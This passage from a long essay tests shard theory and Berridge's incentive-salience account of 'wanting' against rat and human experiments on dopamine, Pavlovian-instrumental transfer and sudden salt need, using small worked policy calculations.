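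The equation fits the drug's effect on firing better than it fits the firing before the drug. With κ at 1, it gives 0.9 for the early cue and 1 for the late one, so the late cue should have produced slightly more firing from the beginning. The firing of untreated neurons instead resembled the prediction error, which for a fully trained animal is 0.81 at the early cue and 0 at the late one. If firing reflected the sum of prediction error and 'wanting', it would be about 1.7 at the early cue and 1 at the late one before the drug, and 1.7 and 3 after it, which matches the observed order both times. But Zhang and colleagues didn't include such a sum in their model. They say that the neurons normally code prediction and shift towards coding incentive salience when dopamine systems are more active.

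They also report that the late cue gained at the early cue's expense, whereas in the calculation the early cue does not change. The model could account for this because it lets a bodily state change γ as well as κ, though two adjustable numbers can fit more results than one. If sensitization made the animal more impatient and lowered γ to 0.5, the early cue would fall to 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that their conclusion assumes the late cue was the more 'wanted' of the two. If it wasn't, the evidence is weaker. They support the assumption by noting that the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the late cue, but a rat that had only learned when the sugar was due would do that too. They call each of their experiments an imperfect test and base their confidence on the evidence as a whole, including work in which amphetamine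 in the nucleus accumbens increased the lever pressing triggered by a sugar cue.

Other laboratories have since recorded from the same region, with mixed results for this reading. *Neural activity in the ventral pallidum* (2016) compared rats that approach a cue with rats that go to where the food will arrive. The cue predicted food equally well for both groups, but it produced more firing in the rats that approached it, and the firing increased with how strongly the cue attracted them. In *Signaling Incentive and Drive in the Primate Ventral Pallidum for Motivational Control*, Fujimoto, Hori and colleagues (2019) found that some neurons there tracked the size of the reward a cue predicted for two macaques, and that the monkeys' satiation also affected activity in the region. These two findings are roughly what one would expect if the region combines learning with bodily state.

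The result that fits least well comes from Richard, Stout and colleagues (2018), in *Ventral pallidal encoding of reward-seeking behavior depends on the underlying associative structure*. They trained rats to make similar-looking movements in response to a cue, either because the movement earned a reward or because the cue predicted one regardless of what the rat did. Many ventral pallidum neurons' responses to the cue predicted how soon a rat would move when the movement earned the reward, but not when the learning was Pavlovian. Since incentive salience is supposed to come from Pavlovian learning, firing in the ventral pallidum can't simply be a measure of it.

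### Looking ahead instead

Instead of relying on κ or a cached value, an animal could use a model of its world to work out what will follow the cue and what that outcome would be worth in its present state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan had proposed a look-ahead system of this kind, and that it could revise a cue's value before the animal tastes anything. They describe their own model as loosely similar to looking one step ahead.

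They reply that an animal that had worked out that sugar was now worth a great deal should keep acting on this between cues. It would be odd for it to drop the conclusion each time the sound stopped and reach it again when the sound returned. Yet the extra lever pressing that a cue provokes dies away when the cue stops, after about 30 seconds, although the drug is still in the rat's brain. The firing of pallidal neurons usually decays within a second of the cue's onset.

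The reply works against a planner that keeps its conclusions in mind, but it has less force against shards. A shard is active only in the right context, so its influence should also come and go with the cue. On either theory, the customer who no longer smells bread should lose interest. Testing whether the wanting fades with the cue therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, but testing an animal in a bodily state it has never experienced still could.

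### Whether dopamine teaches or energises

How a new state could act on a cue depends partly on what dopamine does, which neuroscientists have argued about for thirty years. Some think it is a teaching signal that affects behaviour later, through what the animal has learned, while others think it energises behaviour while it is present. McClure and colleagues thought it did both.

The case that dopamine acts as a teaching signal began with Schultz's recordings. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in the classic monkey experiments followed the prediction error closely. Their firing fell below its usual rate when an expected reward failed to come. But neurons can track an error without causing learning. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) explains that the evidence stayed almost entirely correlational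 until experimenters could switch dopamine neurons on and off quickly and selectively. They did this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues studied an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, it learns very little about a light added to the tone, because the sugar comes as no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived, creating an artificial surprise, the rats learned about the light. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) lists similar effects. Stimulation can teach animals to press levers and can keep a learned response from dying out, and inhibition makes them avoid the place where it happened. When stimulation accompanied the juice that followed a neutral picture, monkeys came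 to prefer that picture within 20 to 25 repetitions.

These experiments establish that a burst of dopamine at the time of the reward changes later behaviour. They don't show what the animal has acquired, and Berridge and Robinson would also expect their "boosting" process to make a cue more attractive after such a burst. In 2018, Benjamin Saunders and colleagues paired a cue with stimulation of dopamine neurons in rats, without any reward. When they stimulated neurons in the ventral tegmental area, which project to the nucleus accumbens, the rats came to approach the cue and would work to see it. When they stimulated neurons in the neighbouring substantia nigra instead, the rats came to move vigorously when the cue appeared but weren't drawn to it. Dopamine can therefore create a pull through learning, and the kind of pull depends on where the dopamine is released.

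Three experiments complicate the idea that dopamine simply gives a cue value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes what happened when dopamine neurons were activated while rats were learning which events go together, in some cases with no reward involved. The cues became associated with whatever followed them, including other cues that had no value, but did not acquire value of their own. If that is right, dopamine can help build the association that Berridge's theory takes as its input, but the association alone does not explain the cue's pull.

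To show that dopamine also energises behaviour, experimenters have to change it after learning is over. Ikemoto and Panksepp's slow runners are one example. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (2019), experimenters trained rats for eight days with a two-minute sound, during which about four food pellets arrived. When they later inhibited the rats' dopamine neurons, the sound prompted much less food seeking, though the rats still went to the food cup to collect the pellets. The rats evidently still knew what the sound meant. Together with the immediate effects of amphetamine, this makes it difficult to argue that dopamine only supports learning.

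The dopamine signal also seems to take the body's state into account. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), animals got half an hour of unlimited food, and the dopamine that a food cue released in the nucleus accumbens fell at once, which a cached value could not explain. But the food itself released as much dopamine as before, and the response to the cue returned promptly once the experimenters paired cue and food again. That quick recovery looks like learning, unless the animals were getting hungry again, so the study gives some support to each side.

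In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues measured in detail the face and body movements of untrained mice as they learned that a cue came before a drink. The strength of a mouse's dopamine response to the first rewards was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how a signal for the cue's value developed. When the researchers altered dopamine within its natural range, the results fitted a neural network that learned a policy directly, with dopamine setting the learning rate. On their account dopamine is closer to the learning rate, α, than to the prediction error, δ.

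Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described another kind of teaching signal in 2025. They trained mice to choose left or right according to a sound, and found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, reflected how unexpected the animal's own movement was, regardless of reward. This signal strengthened the link between a sound and the action the mouse had just taken, whether or not that action was correct. The mice needed reward prediction errors elsewhere to learn the correct action, which the movement signal then made more stable through repetition.

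### What a shard would need

If dopamine's only role were in learning, 'wanting' would be more like a shard. Both would be products of past learning, and the strength of the smell's pull would change only when the customer learned something new or the inputs changed. The similarity would depend on what dopamine helped the customer learn. In McClure and colleagues' version, the customer stores an expectation of reward, which Turner says shards usually don't contain.

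Coddington and colleagues' version is a much better match, because dopamine would set how fast a shard grows. In the baby's one-weight policy, a reward of 1 with α at 1 raised the weight from 0 to 0.5. If dopamine doubled α, the same sip of juice would raise the weight to 1, and she would reach for the next pouch with probability 0.73 instead of 0.62. Greenstreet and colleagues' signal resembles a shard in one way, because it strengthens an action in a context without recording what the action is worth. But it would keep strengthening an action that brought no reward, and a shard is supposed to grow out of reinforcement.

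The evidence that dopamine also acts at the moment of the cue pulls the other way. Shard theory as Pope and Turner wrote it has no counterpart to κ. We could easily give it one by multiplying the weight before it enters the policy:

*p* = sigmoid(κ · *w* · *c*)

After her first rewarded reach, the baby has a weight of 0.5 and, with κ at 1, reaches for a visible pouch with probability 0.62. If κ rises to 3, the probability immediately rises to 0.82. It falls back to 0.62 when κ returns to 1, while the weight stays at 0.5 throughout.

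A defender of shard theory could answer that this is unnecessary, because a shard's context includes signals from elsewhere in the brain, and amphetamine changes those signals. The policy that gave hunger its own weight already worked this way. But hunger gained that weight by being present when reaching was rewarded. Rats given amphetamine for the first time in the test had no such history with it, yet the drug shifted their neurons' response towards the late cue from the first presentations. Changed inputs alone might make a shard stronger, weaker or erratic. If the effect reliably favours the cue closest to the sugar, something other than the history of reinforcement has to explain why.

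## How a reward cue changes actions learned separately

In their story of the baby, Pope and Turner don't say whether a light that predicts free juice would make her work harder at something she had separately learned to do for juice. Psychologists test for this kind of effect, called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in animals and people.

Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon proposed experiments of this kind in 1967. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026), they thought the important product of Pavlovian learning was a motivational or emotional state, rather than any particular reflex, and that this state should affect whatever learned action an animal was performing. Transfer is a useful test of shard theory because shard theory, unlike incentive salience, doesn't come from this line of thought.

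### The three phases

In one of the first two phases, a rat learns that a cue predicts free food. In the other, it learns that pressing a lever earns food, with the cue absent. These two phases can come in either order. In the last phase, the lever is available and the experimenter presents the cue from time to time, but no food comes. The experimenter compares how fast the rat presses with the cue on and with it off.

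The test omits food, so food can't strengthen the presses the rat makes during the cue. The experimenter fixes when the cue comes on, so the rat can't be pressing to produce it. The cue also can't trigger a pressing habit, because it was absent from lever training. Any extra pressing must therefore come from what the rat learned about the cue alone.

Rats soon give up pressing when no food comes. Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, analysed only the first two or three presentations of each cue because the rats pressed so much less during later ones.

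### Which lever, and how hard

Campese and Laurent (2023), in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, define two forms of transfer by how the cue affects action. In specific transfer, a cue for one food guides the animal towards the action that earns that food and away from actions that earn something else. Similarly, the smell of bread might lead our customer to buy bread rather than soup. In general transfer, a cue for food makes the animal work harder even at an action that earns a different food, much as the smell of bread might make the customer hurry to a soup stall next door.

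Transfer depends on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in emotional learning, but laboratories used to disagree about which part. Some found that rats lost the effect after damage to the basolateral part, others only after damage to the central nucleus. In *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, Corbit and Balleine (2005) noticed that the first group of laboratories had given rats two levers and two foods, while the second had used a single lever and a single cue, so the two groups may have been measuring different things.

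To find out, they tested for both forms in the same animals. They damaged the basolateral amygdala in some rats and the central nucleus in others, and gave a third group a sham operation. Each rat then learned to press two levers, each for a different food. The two foods came from a set of three: pellets, sugar water, and a salted solution of the carbohydrate polycose. By the end of training, one press in ten produced food.

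Each rat then had ten sessions without levers. It heard a tone, a clicker and white noise, each for two minutes at a time, and during each sound a different food arrived about every 30 seconds. Two of the sounds were paired with foods the rat had earned by pressing levers. The third was paired with a food it had never earned that way, so any effect of that sound on pressing would have to be general. In the tests, the rat had access to one lever at a time and received no food.

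When no sound was playing, the rats with sham operations pressed 2.5 times a minute, those with basolateral damage 3.1 times, and those with damage to the central nucleus 3.6 times, differences that could be due to chance. The rats with sham operations pressed a lever more during the sound for that lever's food than during the sound for the other lever's food. They also pressed more during the sound for the third food. Rats with central damage showed only the first effect, specific transfer, and rats with basolateral damage showed only the second, general transfer. If each can occur without the other, general transfer can't just be a weaker kind of specific transfer, or the reverse.

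This is good evidence for two processes, although each group had only 10 to 12 rats and one key statistic is unclear. Corbit and Balleine call the loss of general transfer after damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala significant, but the printed probability is "p < 0.38", presumably a misprint. Studies of damage to the nucleus accumbens also support the division. Its inner core seems to matter for general transfer and its outer shell for specific transfer, although the two studies came from different laboratories and each study tested only one form of transfer.

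Two details don't fit the idea that every food cue supplies a general boost, with a specific effect added on top. In the intact rats, the sound for the other lever's food didn't increase pressing, though it predicted food just as well as the third sound did. The other lever was absent, so the rats can't have been occupied with pressing it. Corbit and Balleine suggest that bringing one action to mind inhibits the others, though they say this inhibition is poorly understood. In an earlier experiment with only two sounds, rats with basolateral damage didn't press above their usual rate during either sound. If they had lost only the specific effect, both sounds should still have increased their pressing.

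People show a similar division when the outcomes are unpleasant. In *Triggering Avoidance* (2017), cues for particular unpleasant outcomes changed only which response people chose, while general transfer appeared only in how forcefully they responded. *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control over fight or flight decisions* (2025) describes a game in which particular surroundings predicted particular monsters, and players had separately learned whether to fight or flee each monster. In surroundings that predicted a familiar monster, players tended to choose the response suited to it. Surroundings that predicted a new monster increased both kinds of response.

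### Amphetamine and the sucrose lever

Berridge has used transfer mainly to find out what dopamine does. Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, trained rats for two weeks in a box with two levers, only one of which earned sucrose pellets. They then immobilized the levers and taught the rats that a 30-second light came before three free pellets. A control group got the same number of lights and pellets, but at unrelated times.

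Before each test, the researchers injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, into the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Over the next half hour the light came on five times. There was no sucrose, and pressing had no effect on the light.

The light made the rats press the sucrose lever more, and amphetamine greatly increased this effect. Wyvell and Berridge analysed the square roots of the press counts, which keeps a few very high counts from dominating. On that scale, the difference in pressing with and without the light was 0.77 when the injection contained no drug. It rose to 1.35, 1.84 and 2.10 after doses of 2, 10 and 20 micrograms. When the light went off, pressing returned to about the rate seen without the drug. When there was no light, amphetamine slightly increased pressing on the lever that had never produced a reward, which Wyvell and Berridge attributed to mild general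 stimulation. In the control group, the light did not change the drug's effect.

Another flaw in the set-up was that the bulb was inside the sucrose lever, so a rat might have pressed because the light attracted it. For a further group, the cue was therefore a sound from loudspeakers on the wall, and the levers were out of the box while the rats learned about it. Amphetamine still raised pressing during the sound to more than twice its level without the drug, and attraction to a lit lever can't explain that increase.

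Wyvell and Berridge also tested whether amphetamine made sucrose more enjoyable. They gave the same doses to other rats, ran a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine into their mouths, and counted their facial reactions in slow-motion video. Positive reactions, such as rhythmic tongue movements, didn't increase at any dose and tended to decrease slightly. These results count against the simple explanation that amphetamine made rats work for sucrose by making it taste better, although the comparison is imperfect because these rats had unlimited food at home and no cue came before the taste.

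A chemical that the brain releases under stress can have much the same effect as increased dopamine signalling. In *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* (2006), injections of this chemical made rats press more during the cue but not between cues. It is therefore another candidate for what Zhang and colleagues later called κ, the present state of the brain and body that scales a cue's pull.

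The experiment leaves it unclear which form of transfer amphetamine magnified. The cue and the first lever had the same outcome, as in specific transfer. But the second lever had never earned anything, so a general boost to any action that had ever brought food would also have raised pressing only on the first lever. *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* (2012), a review of the brain systems involved, cites the experiment as evidence about general transfer, yet the injections went into the shell, where damage had removed specific transfer. A third cue like Corbit and Balleine's, for a food the rats had never worked for, could have helped settle the question.

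Wyvell and Berridge expected incentive salience to have two effects. A more attractive cue should draw the animal towards it, and the cue should also make the brain's representation of sucrose more 'wanted', so that the animal works harder to get sucrose. The cue would then affect lever pressing through a representation of the reward, and shard theory needs a similar mechanism.

### What shard theory predicts

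Pope and Turner say that a shard is most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. Rats learned to press in a box without the cue, so this claim gives no reason to expect the cue to increase pressing. We might even expect the cue to reduce pressing, because it makes the box less like the one the rats trained in.

We can check this with a small policy like the baby's. The rat has one weight for the sight of a lever that earns pellets and another for a tone that predicts pellets. Each update to a weight is multiplied by that weight's input. The tone was off whenever pressing brought pellets, so its weight stays at 0. One rewarded press raises the lever's weight to 0.5, and the rat then presses with probability 0.62, whether the tone is on or off. Pairing the tone with free pellets doesn't change the tone's weight either, because there is no lever to press.

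The policy needs an input that was active in both kinds of training. Suppose one of its inputs is a representation of pellets, which is active when the rat has pellets in mind. If this representation is active during the first rewarded press, perhaps because the rat has just eaten a pellet, its weight also rises to 0.5. The rat separately learns that the tone predicts pellets, so the tone activates the representation in the test. The probability of pressing is then sigmoid(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.73. A noise that predicts sucrose activates a different representation, which has no weight in this part of the policy, so the probability stays at 0.62.

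Shard theory permits this arrangement, because a shard's context can include the learner's predictions. A more sophisticated rat could get the same result by planning, if the tone activated a pellet shard that bid for whatever the rat's world model predicted would lead to pellets. Corbit and Balleine's explanation of specific transfer is much like the simpler version. They propose that the cue retrieves a memory of its food's sensory features, which then retrieves the action that earned that food.

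Specific transfer is weak support for shard theory, because if the rats had ignored the tone, a shard theorist could have said that they didn't have pellets in mind while learning to press. A more demanding test would measure how strongly each rat's brain represents the food during lever training and check whether rats with stronger representations later show more transfer.

General transfer is harder to explain this way. The sound for the third food should activate a representation of a food that neither lever produced, so it should have no effect on pressing. One solution is to let a food cue multiply the weights of every action that has earned food. With a gain of 2, the lever's weight of 0.5 counts as 1, and the probability of pressing is again 0.73. The table compares these policies with the behavior of Corbit and Balleine's intact rats, using the pellet lever as the example.

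| What is playing | Sights and sounds only | With a representation of each food | With a gain of 2 for any food cue | Intact rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Usual rate |
| Sound for pellets | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 | More pressing |
| Sound for the other lever's food | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | No increase |
| Sound for a food never earned | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | More pressing |

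None of the policies fits every row. Combining the food representations with the gain gives 0.88 for the pellet sound, which fits, but wrongly predicts more pressing during the sound for the other lever's food. A single shard for food in general would give the same wrong prediction.

Pope and Turner say that an active shard may bid against plans that don't lead to its goal, making them less likely. A sucrose shard could therefore bid against pressing for pellets and cancel the general gain. However, a shard for the third food should then bid against pressing either lever, but the rats pressed more. We would have to add that a shard bids against other plans only when it has learned a lever press of its own. That could be true, but the theory gives us no reason to expect it, and Corbit and Balleine had no ready explanation either.

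### When the food is no longer worth having

Devaluing the food is a sharper test because it separates a cue's information from its appeal. If a cue increases lever pressing by making the food it predicts attractive, the effect should shrink once the animal no longer wants that food. The effect could survive if the cue only reminds the animal of the food, which in turn reminds it of the lever.

Rescorla in 1994 and Peter Holland in 2004 found that specific transfer survived in rats after they made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. Lingawi and colleagues used satiety instead, and tested both forms of transfer.

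The first experiment tested general transfer. Rats learned that a sound predicted one kind of pellet and that pressing a lever earned another kind. Before the test, one group ate as much as they liked of the pellet that the sound predicted, a second group did the same with a third kind not used in training, and a third group wasn't fed. The sound made only the unfed rats press the lever more, so general transfer disappeared in both fed groups. The fed rats still put their heads into the food cup more often during the sound than during a neutral one, so they hadn't forgotten what it predicted.

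Eating the third pellet shouldn't have reduced the appeal of the predicted pellet in particular, and a separate check confirmed that the rats could tell the pellets apart. So general transfer seems to depend on hunger rather than on the value of the food that the cue predicts. Holland found that general transfer survived when he paired the predicted food with illness, which seems to conflict with the pellet results. Lingawi and colleagues suspect that his procedure devalued the food less. But his rats would also still have been hungry, and the pellet results suggest that this could be why transfer survived.

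Being full weakened specific transfer less. In a second experiment, each of two sounds signalled a different food, and each of two levers earned one of those foods. Before one test, the rats ate their fill of both foods. They pressed much less overall, but each sound still made them favour the lever that had earned the same food, though less than when they were hungry. In a third experiment, rats ate their fill of only one food. The sound for that food still steered them towards its lever, but less strongly than the other sound steered them towards the other lever.

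Lingawi and colleagues think a model by Balleine and Sean Ostlund explains the mixture. In this model, a cue reminds the animal of its food's features, and this selects an action regardless of the food's current value. That value then controls how readily the animal starts the action and how vigorously it performs it. A drop in the food's value can therefore weaken transfer without changing which action the cue favors.

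Results from other laboratories are mixed. *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats* (2022) used 23 rats, two levers and two foods, and Lingawi and colleagues count its results as matching their own. But Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found that filling up on a food disrupted specific transfer. They point out that eating a lot of one food may both lower its value and make the animal so used to its taste and smell that it responds to them less. If so, a cue might fail to affect the rat's actions because it no longer brings the food vividly to mind, and the disruption would be weak evidence about the role of value.

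Basolateral damage also impairs choices that depend on a food's current value. Corbit and Balleine fed rats one of two foods, then let them choose between the levers with no sounds playing. Intact rats avoided the lever for the food they had just eaten, while rats with basolateral damage pressed both about equally. These rats could still tell the foods apart when eating, and they began to favour the lever for the other food once pressing produced food again. So the same region supports these choices and a cue effect that largely survives a fall in the food's value. Both need a memory of the particular food, and the damage probably impaired that memory.

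### Worthless money and beliefs about the next press

Results conflict more sharply in experiments with people. Watson and colleagues found in 2014 that specific transfer survived devaluation, and several later studies found the same. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-imaging study in which people learned which key earned popcorn and which earned Smarties, then ate one of the two until they were full. Pictures associated with that snack still made them work for it.

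Other experiments have found the opposite, often when the reward lost all its value. In the first, people earned two currencies in an imaginary stock market and then heard that one had collapsed. The cue for that currency no longer increased responding. In another, the experimenters added something unpleasant-tasting to a lemonade reward. This abolished transfer when people had to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but not when they would drink it later.

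Eder and colleagues repeated the currency experiment with 41 people in a brain scanner, after registering their analysis in advance. The participants learned which geometric shapes went with which of three fictitious currencies, and which button earned each currency. At first, 50 units of any currency were worth one euro. When participants saw a shape, they pressed the button for its currency more. Participants then read that a financial crisis had made one currency worthless.

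The announcement alone reduced presses for the worthless currency from an average of 9.7 in eight seconds to 1.1 when a neutral shape was on the screen. The shape associated with that currency no longer had a reliable effect, while the other two shapes worked as well as before. The change was probably larger because the same message made the two surviving currencies two and a half times as valuable, with 20 units of either now buying a euro.

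The experimenters had expected people to still feel the cue's influence but suppress it. If so, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region they associate with allocating mental control, should have been more active when the shape for the worthless currency appeared. Instead, it was less active than before. The shape may have stopped encouraging the response, rather than encouraging one that people then suppressed.

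Satiety is a much milder treatment. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)* (2025), devaluation lowered 58 people's ratings of a reward from 3.5 to 2.1, but they still made 261 responses for it, compared with 354 for the alternative. People who still find something fairly pleasant have little reason to resist a cue for it. This difference in the strength of devaluation could explain many of the conflicting human results, but it less easily explains why transfer survives in rats that have been ill after eating the food.

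Seabrooke and colleagues argued in 2017 that people's transfer reflects beliefs about which action will be rewarded. Someone who sees a picture associated with popcorn during the test may infer that popcorn is available now and that the popcorn key is the one to press. This belief could persist after popcorn loses value, because feeling full doesn't change what the picture seems to indicate. Eder and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions reversed the direction of specific transfer without any training, provided that people had enough attention to spare. A chain of associations built up through training can't easily explain that reversal.

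If this is right, much of what looks like cue-triggered motivation in people is closer to inference. That would weaken the link with 'wanting', which is supposed to work without considered judgement. Shard theory could explain the result more easily, because its shards can use a world model's predictions, such as the belief that the popcorn key will be rewarded. The currency result also fits a shard aimed at euros that bids for whichever currency can buy them, but not a shard that simply repeats the button presses that past reward strengthened. Again, shard theory allows for both kinds of shard but doesn't predict which one to expect in a given experiment.

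### Choice, vigour and the shard

Specific transfer is the form that resembles a shard. It favours one action over others because of what that action leads to, and only when something has brought that outcome to mind. In most of the rat experiments, it persists after the outcome has lost much of its value, as we might expect of an influence that grew out of past reward but doesn't contain an estimate of reward. *Triggering Avoidance* found that extra training of the actions strengthened specific but not general transfer, and shards should also strengthen with repeated reinforcement.

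The resemblance depends on the shared representation of the outcome. Without it, the claim that shards are most active where reward strengthened them predicts no transfer. Pavlovian learning connects the cue to this representation, and it doesn't need to reinforce any action to do so. A shard theorist who relies on the representation therefore accepts that a shard's activation depends partly on a kind of learning that shard theory barely covers.

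General transfer is more like a change in vigour. It can increase an action that has nothing to do with the predicted food, and satiety abolished it in rats even when they had filled up on a different food. Other states may also affect it. *Dawn of the dread* (2026) found that threatening virtual-reality scenes strengthened people's general transfer and left specific transfer unchanged. But its introduction describes general transfer as the form that persists when the reward loses value and links specific transfer to goals, the reverse of what Lingawi and colleagues found in rats. The label "habit" therefore isn't a reliable guide to either form.

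Incentive salience shares features with both general and specific transfer. Like general transfer, 'wanting' depends on the state of the body and brain and can make an animal work harder. But it is supposed to attach to a particular cue and its reward, which makes it more selective than a general rise in vigour. Wyvell and Berridge's experiment fits this description, since amphetamine increased pressing for sucrose during a sucrose cue. But the rats had only one rewarded lever, so the experiment can't show whether the drug made them seek sucrose in particular or work harder for food of any kind.

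## What happens to a cue's pull when the body's needs change

The bakery customer has been hungry and full thousands of times, and so have most laboratory rats. If fullness weakens the pull of a smell or a sound, that may be because they learned at earlier meals that food is less good on a full stomach. To test whether a need can change a cue's pull without such learning, an experimenter has to put the animal in a state it has never been in.

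A severe lack of salt is a good candidate. Laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so the rats rarely if ever run short, and an experimenter can bring on the need overnight with injections. The need also reverses the rat's response to a very salty solution, which normally makes it gape in disgust. A rat short of sodium reacts to the solution much as it would to something sweet.

### The salt lever

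Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue that rats had learned to avoid could immediately become attractive. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who developed the theory with Berridge.) They fitted twelve rats with tubes leading into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and when it withdrew eight seconds later, the tube squirted in water three times as salty as the sea. The rat could neither trigger nor prevent the squirt. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was not paired with either liquid.

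After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

The experimenters then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the brain signals of sodium loss. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

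Later that day the squirts of salt water resumed. The rats now licked their lips and paws about 40 times as often as on earlier days, and showed less than half as much disgust. But tasting the salt didn't make them any keener on the lever, which already attracted them. The rats then had several days to restore their sodium. When the experimenters presented the salt lever alone again, it had lost most of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

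The rats' responses to the other levers didn't change, which counts against a general rise in excitement. Robinson and Berridge concede that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive. That could explain why they nibbled a lever at all, but not why they began to nibble the salt lever and still ignored the one that predicted nothing.

In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. In rats that needed salt and were presented with the salt lever, Fos in part of the nucleus accumbens was about 1,700 per cent higher than in normal rats. The combination also raised Fos by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Need alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. This fits Berridge's view that the pull arises when a cue meets a relevant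 bodily state. But each condition had only a few rats, and the researchers didn't block dopamine to test whether the rats would then ignore the lever.

Dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt when the body needs it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste pushed these neurons' activity below its usual level in normal rats. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those previously recorded for sugar. But these rats were tasting salt, so the result can't explain how a lever became attractive to depleted rats before they had tasted any.

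### Salt cues that a rat cannot approach

Berridge's laboratory had already seen a similar reversal in the ventral pallidum, the region it recorded from in the amphetamine experiment. Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) reported the recordings in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, and Zhang and colleagues used them to support the κ model.

One tone predicted the same very salty water, another predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. At first, only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. After the injections, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, although the rats had not tasted salt in the new state. The neurons' response to the other two tones stayed the same. A rat can't run to a tone and nibble it, so the firing wasn't just a by-product of approaching the cue.

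The recordings are less informative about whether the cue had gone from bad to good. A neuron can't fire less than zero times a second, so low firing could mean that a cue is repellent or merely dull. Zhang and colleagues accept that κ could be multiplying a pull that was small to begin with, which would explain the recordings without a reversal of sign. The lever experiment is better evidence of a reversal, because the rats had visibly retreated from the cue.

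Other laboratories have found the same flexibility with different cues. In experiments by Fudim and by Rescorla and Freberg, rats that had drunk salt in a distinctively flavoured liquid later sought out the flavour alone when short of sodium. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* describes rats that drank a salt solution in one compartment and water in another. After both liquids were removed, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the deprived rats were returned to normal and the normal rats were deprived, each group's preference reversed.

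The compartments also help answer a possible objection to the lever experiment, which is that the rats might have approached the salt lever because they were thirsty. A diuretic makes an animal lose water as well as sodium, and the salt lever had always brought liquid, so the rats could have relied on what they already knew about thirst. But if sodium depletion only made rats seek liquid, they should have had no reason to choose the salt compartment over the water one.

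### Why a cached value stays negative

We can now see exactly where a learner with a cached value goes wrong, even if it can sense its own need for salt. Let *c* be 1 when the salt lever is out and 0 otherwise, and let *d* be 1 in salt need and 0 in the normal state. The value of the lever is

*V* = *w*·*c* + *u*·*c*·*d*

The weight *w* holds what the lever is worth in general, and *u* holds the difference that need makes. After each squirt, the prediction error δ changes both:

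Δ*w* = α · δ · *c*

Δ*u* = α · δ · *c* · *d*

Throughout training *d* is 0, so every update to *u* is 0 and *u* stays at its starting value of 0. If the salt water is worth −1.3, the figure Zhang and colleagues use for an unpleasant outcome in their simulations, *w* ends up near −1.3. On the day of the test *d* becomes 1 for the first time, but the lever's value is still about −1.3 + 0 = −1.3, so the rat should retreat as before.

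Tasting the salt would correct this. Suppose the salt is now worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first taste produces an error of 2.3 and raises each weight by 0.46, which brings the lever's value to −0.38. A second taste brings it to 0.17. This learner would start to approach the lever after two squirts, whereas the real rats approached it before any.

The additive form of the κ model gives the right answer, a positive pull, once κ exceeds about 3.7. The pull here is −1.3 + log κ, which is 0.31 when κ is 5. The rats were almost as keen on the salt lever as on the sugar lever, and if the sugar lever had a value of 1.3, κ would have to be about 13.5 for the salt lever to match it.

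The calculation assumes that *u* starts at 0. In a real brain, or a large neural network, the need signal might start with some arbitrary connection to the lever's value, so a new need would have some effect. But arbitrary connections would raise the lever's value for some rats and lower it for others, and would affect the other levers too. Nearly all the rats in the experiment changed in the same, useful direction, and only towards the lever that predicted salt.

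### Rats that had to taste before they pressed

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats can be surprisingly slow to act on a new need. Their experiments are the main evidence on incentive learning and seem at first to contradict the salt experiment. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) compares the two.

Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both the lever and the chain. Sugar water would have been the better choice, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain.

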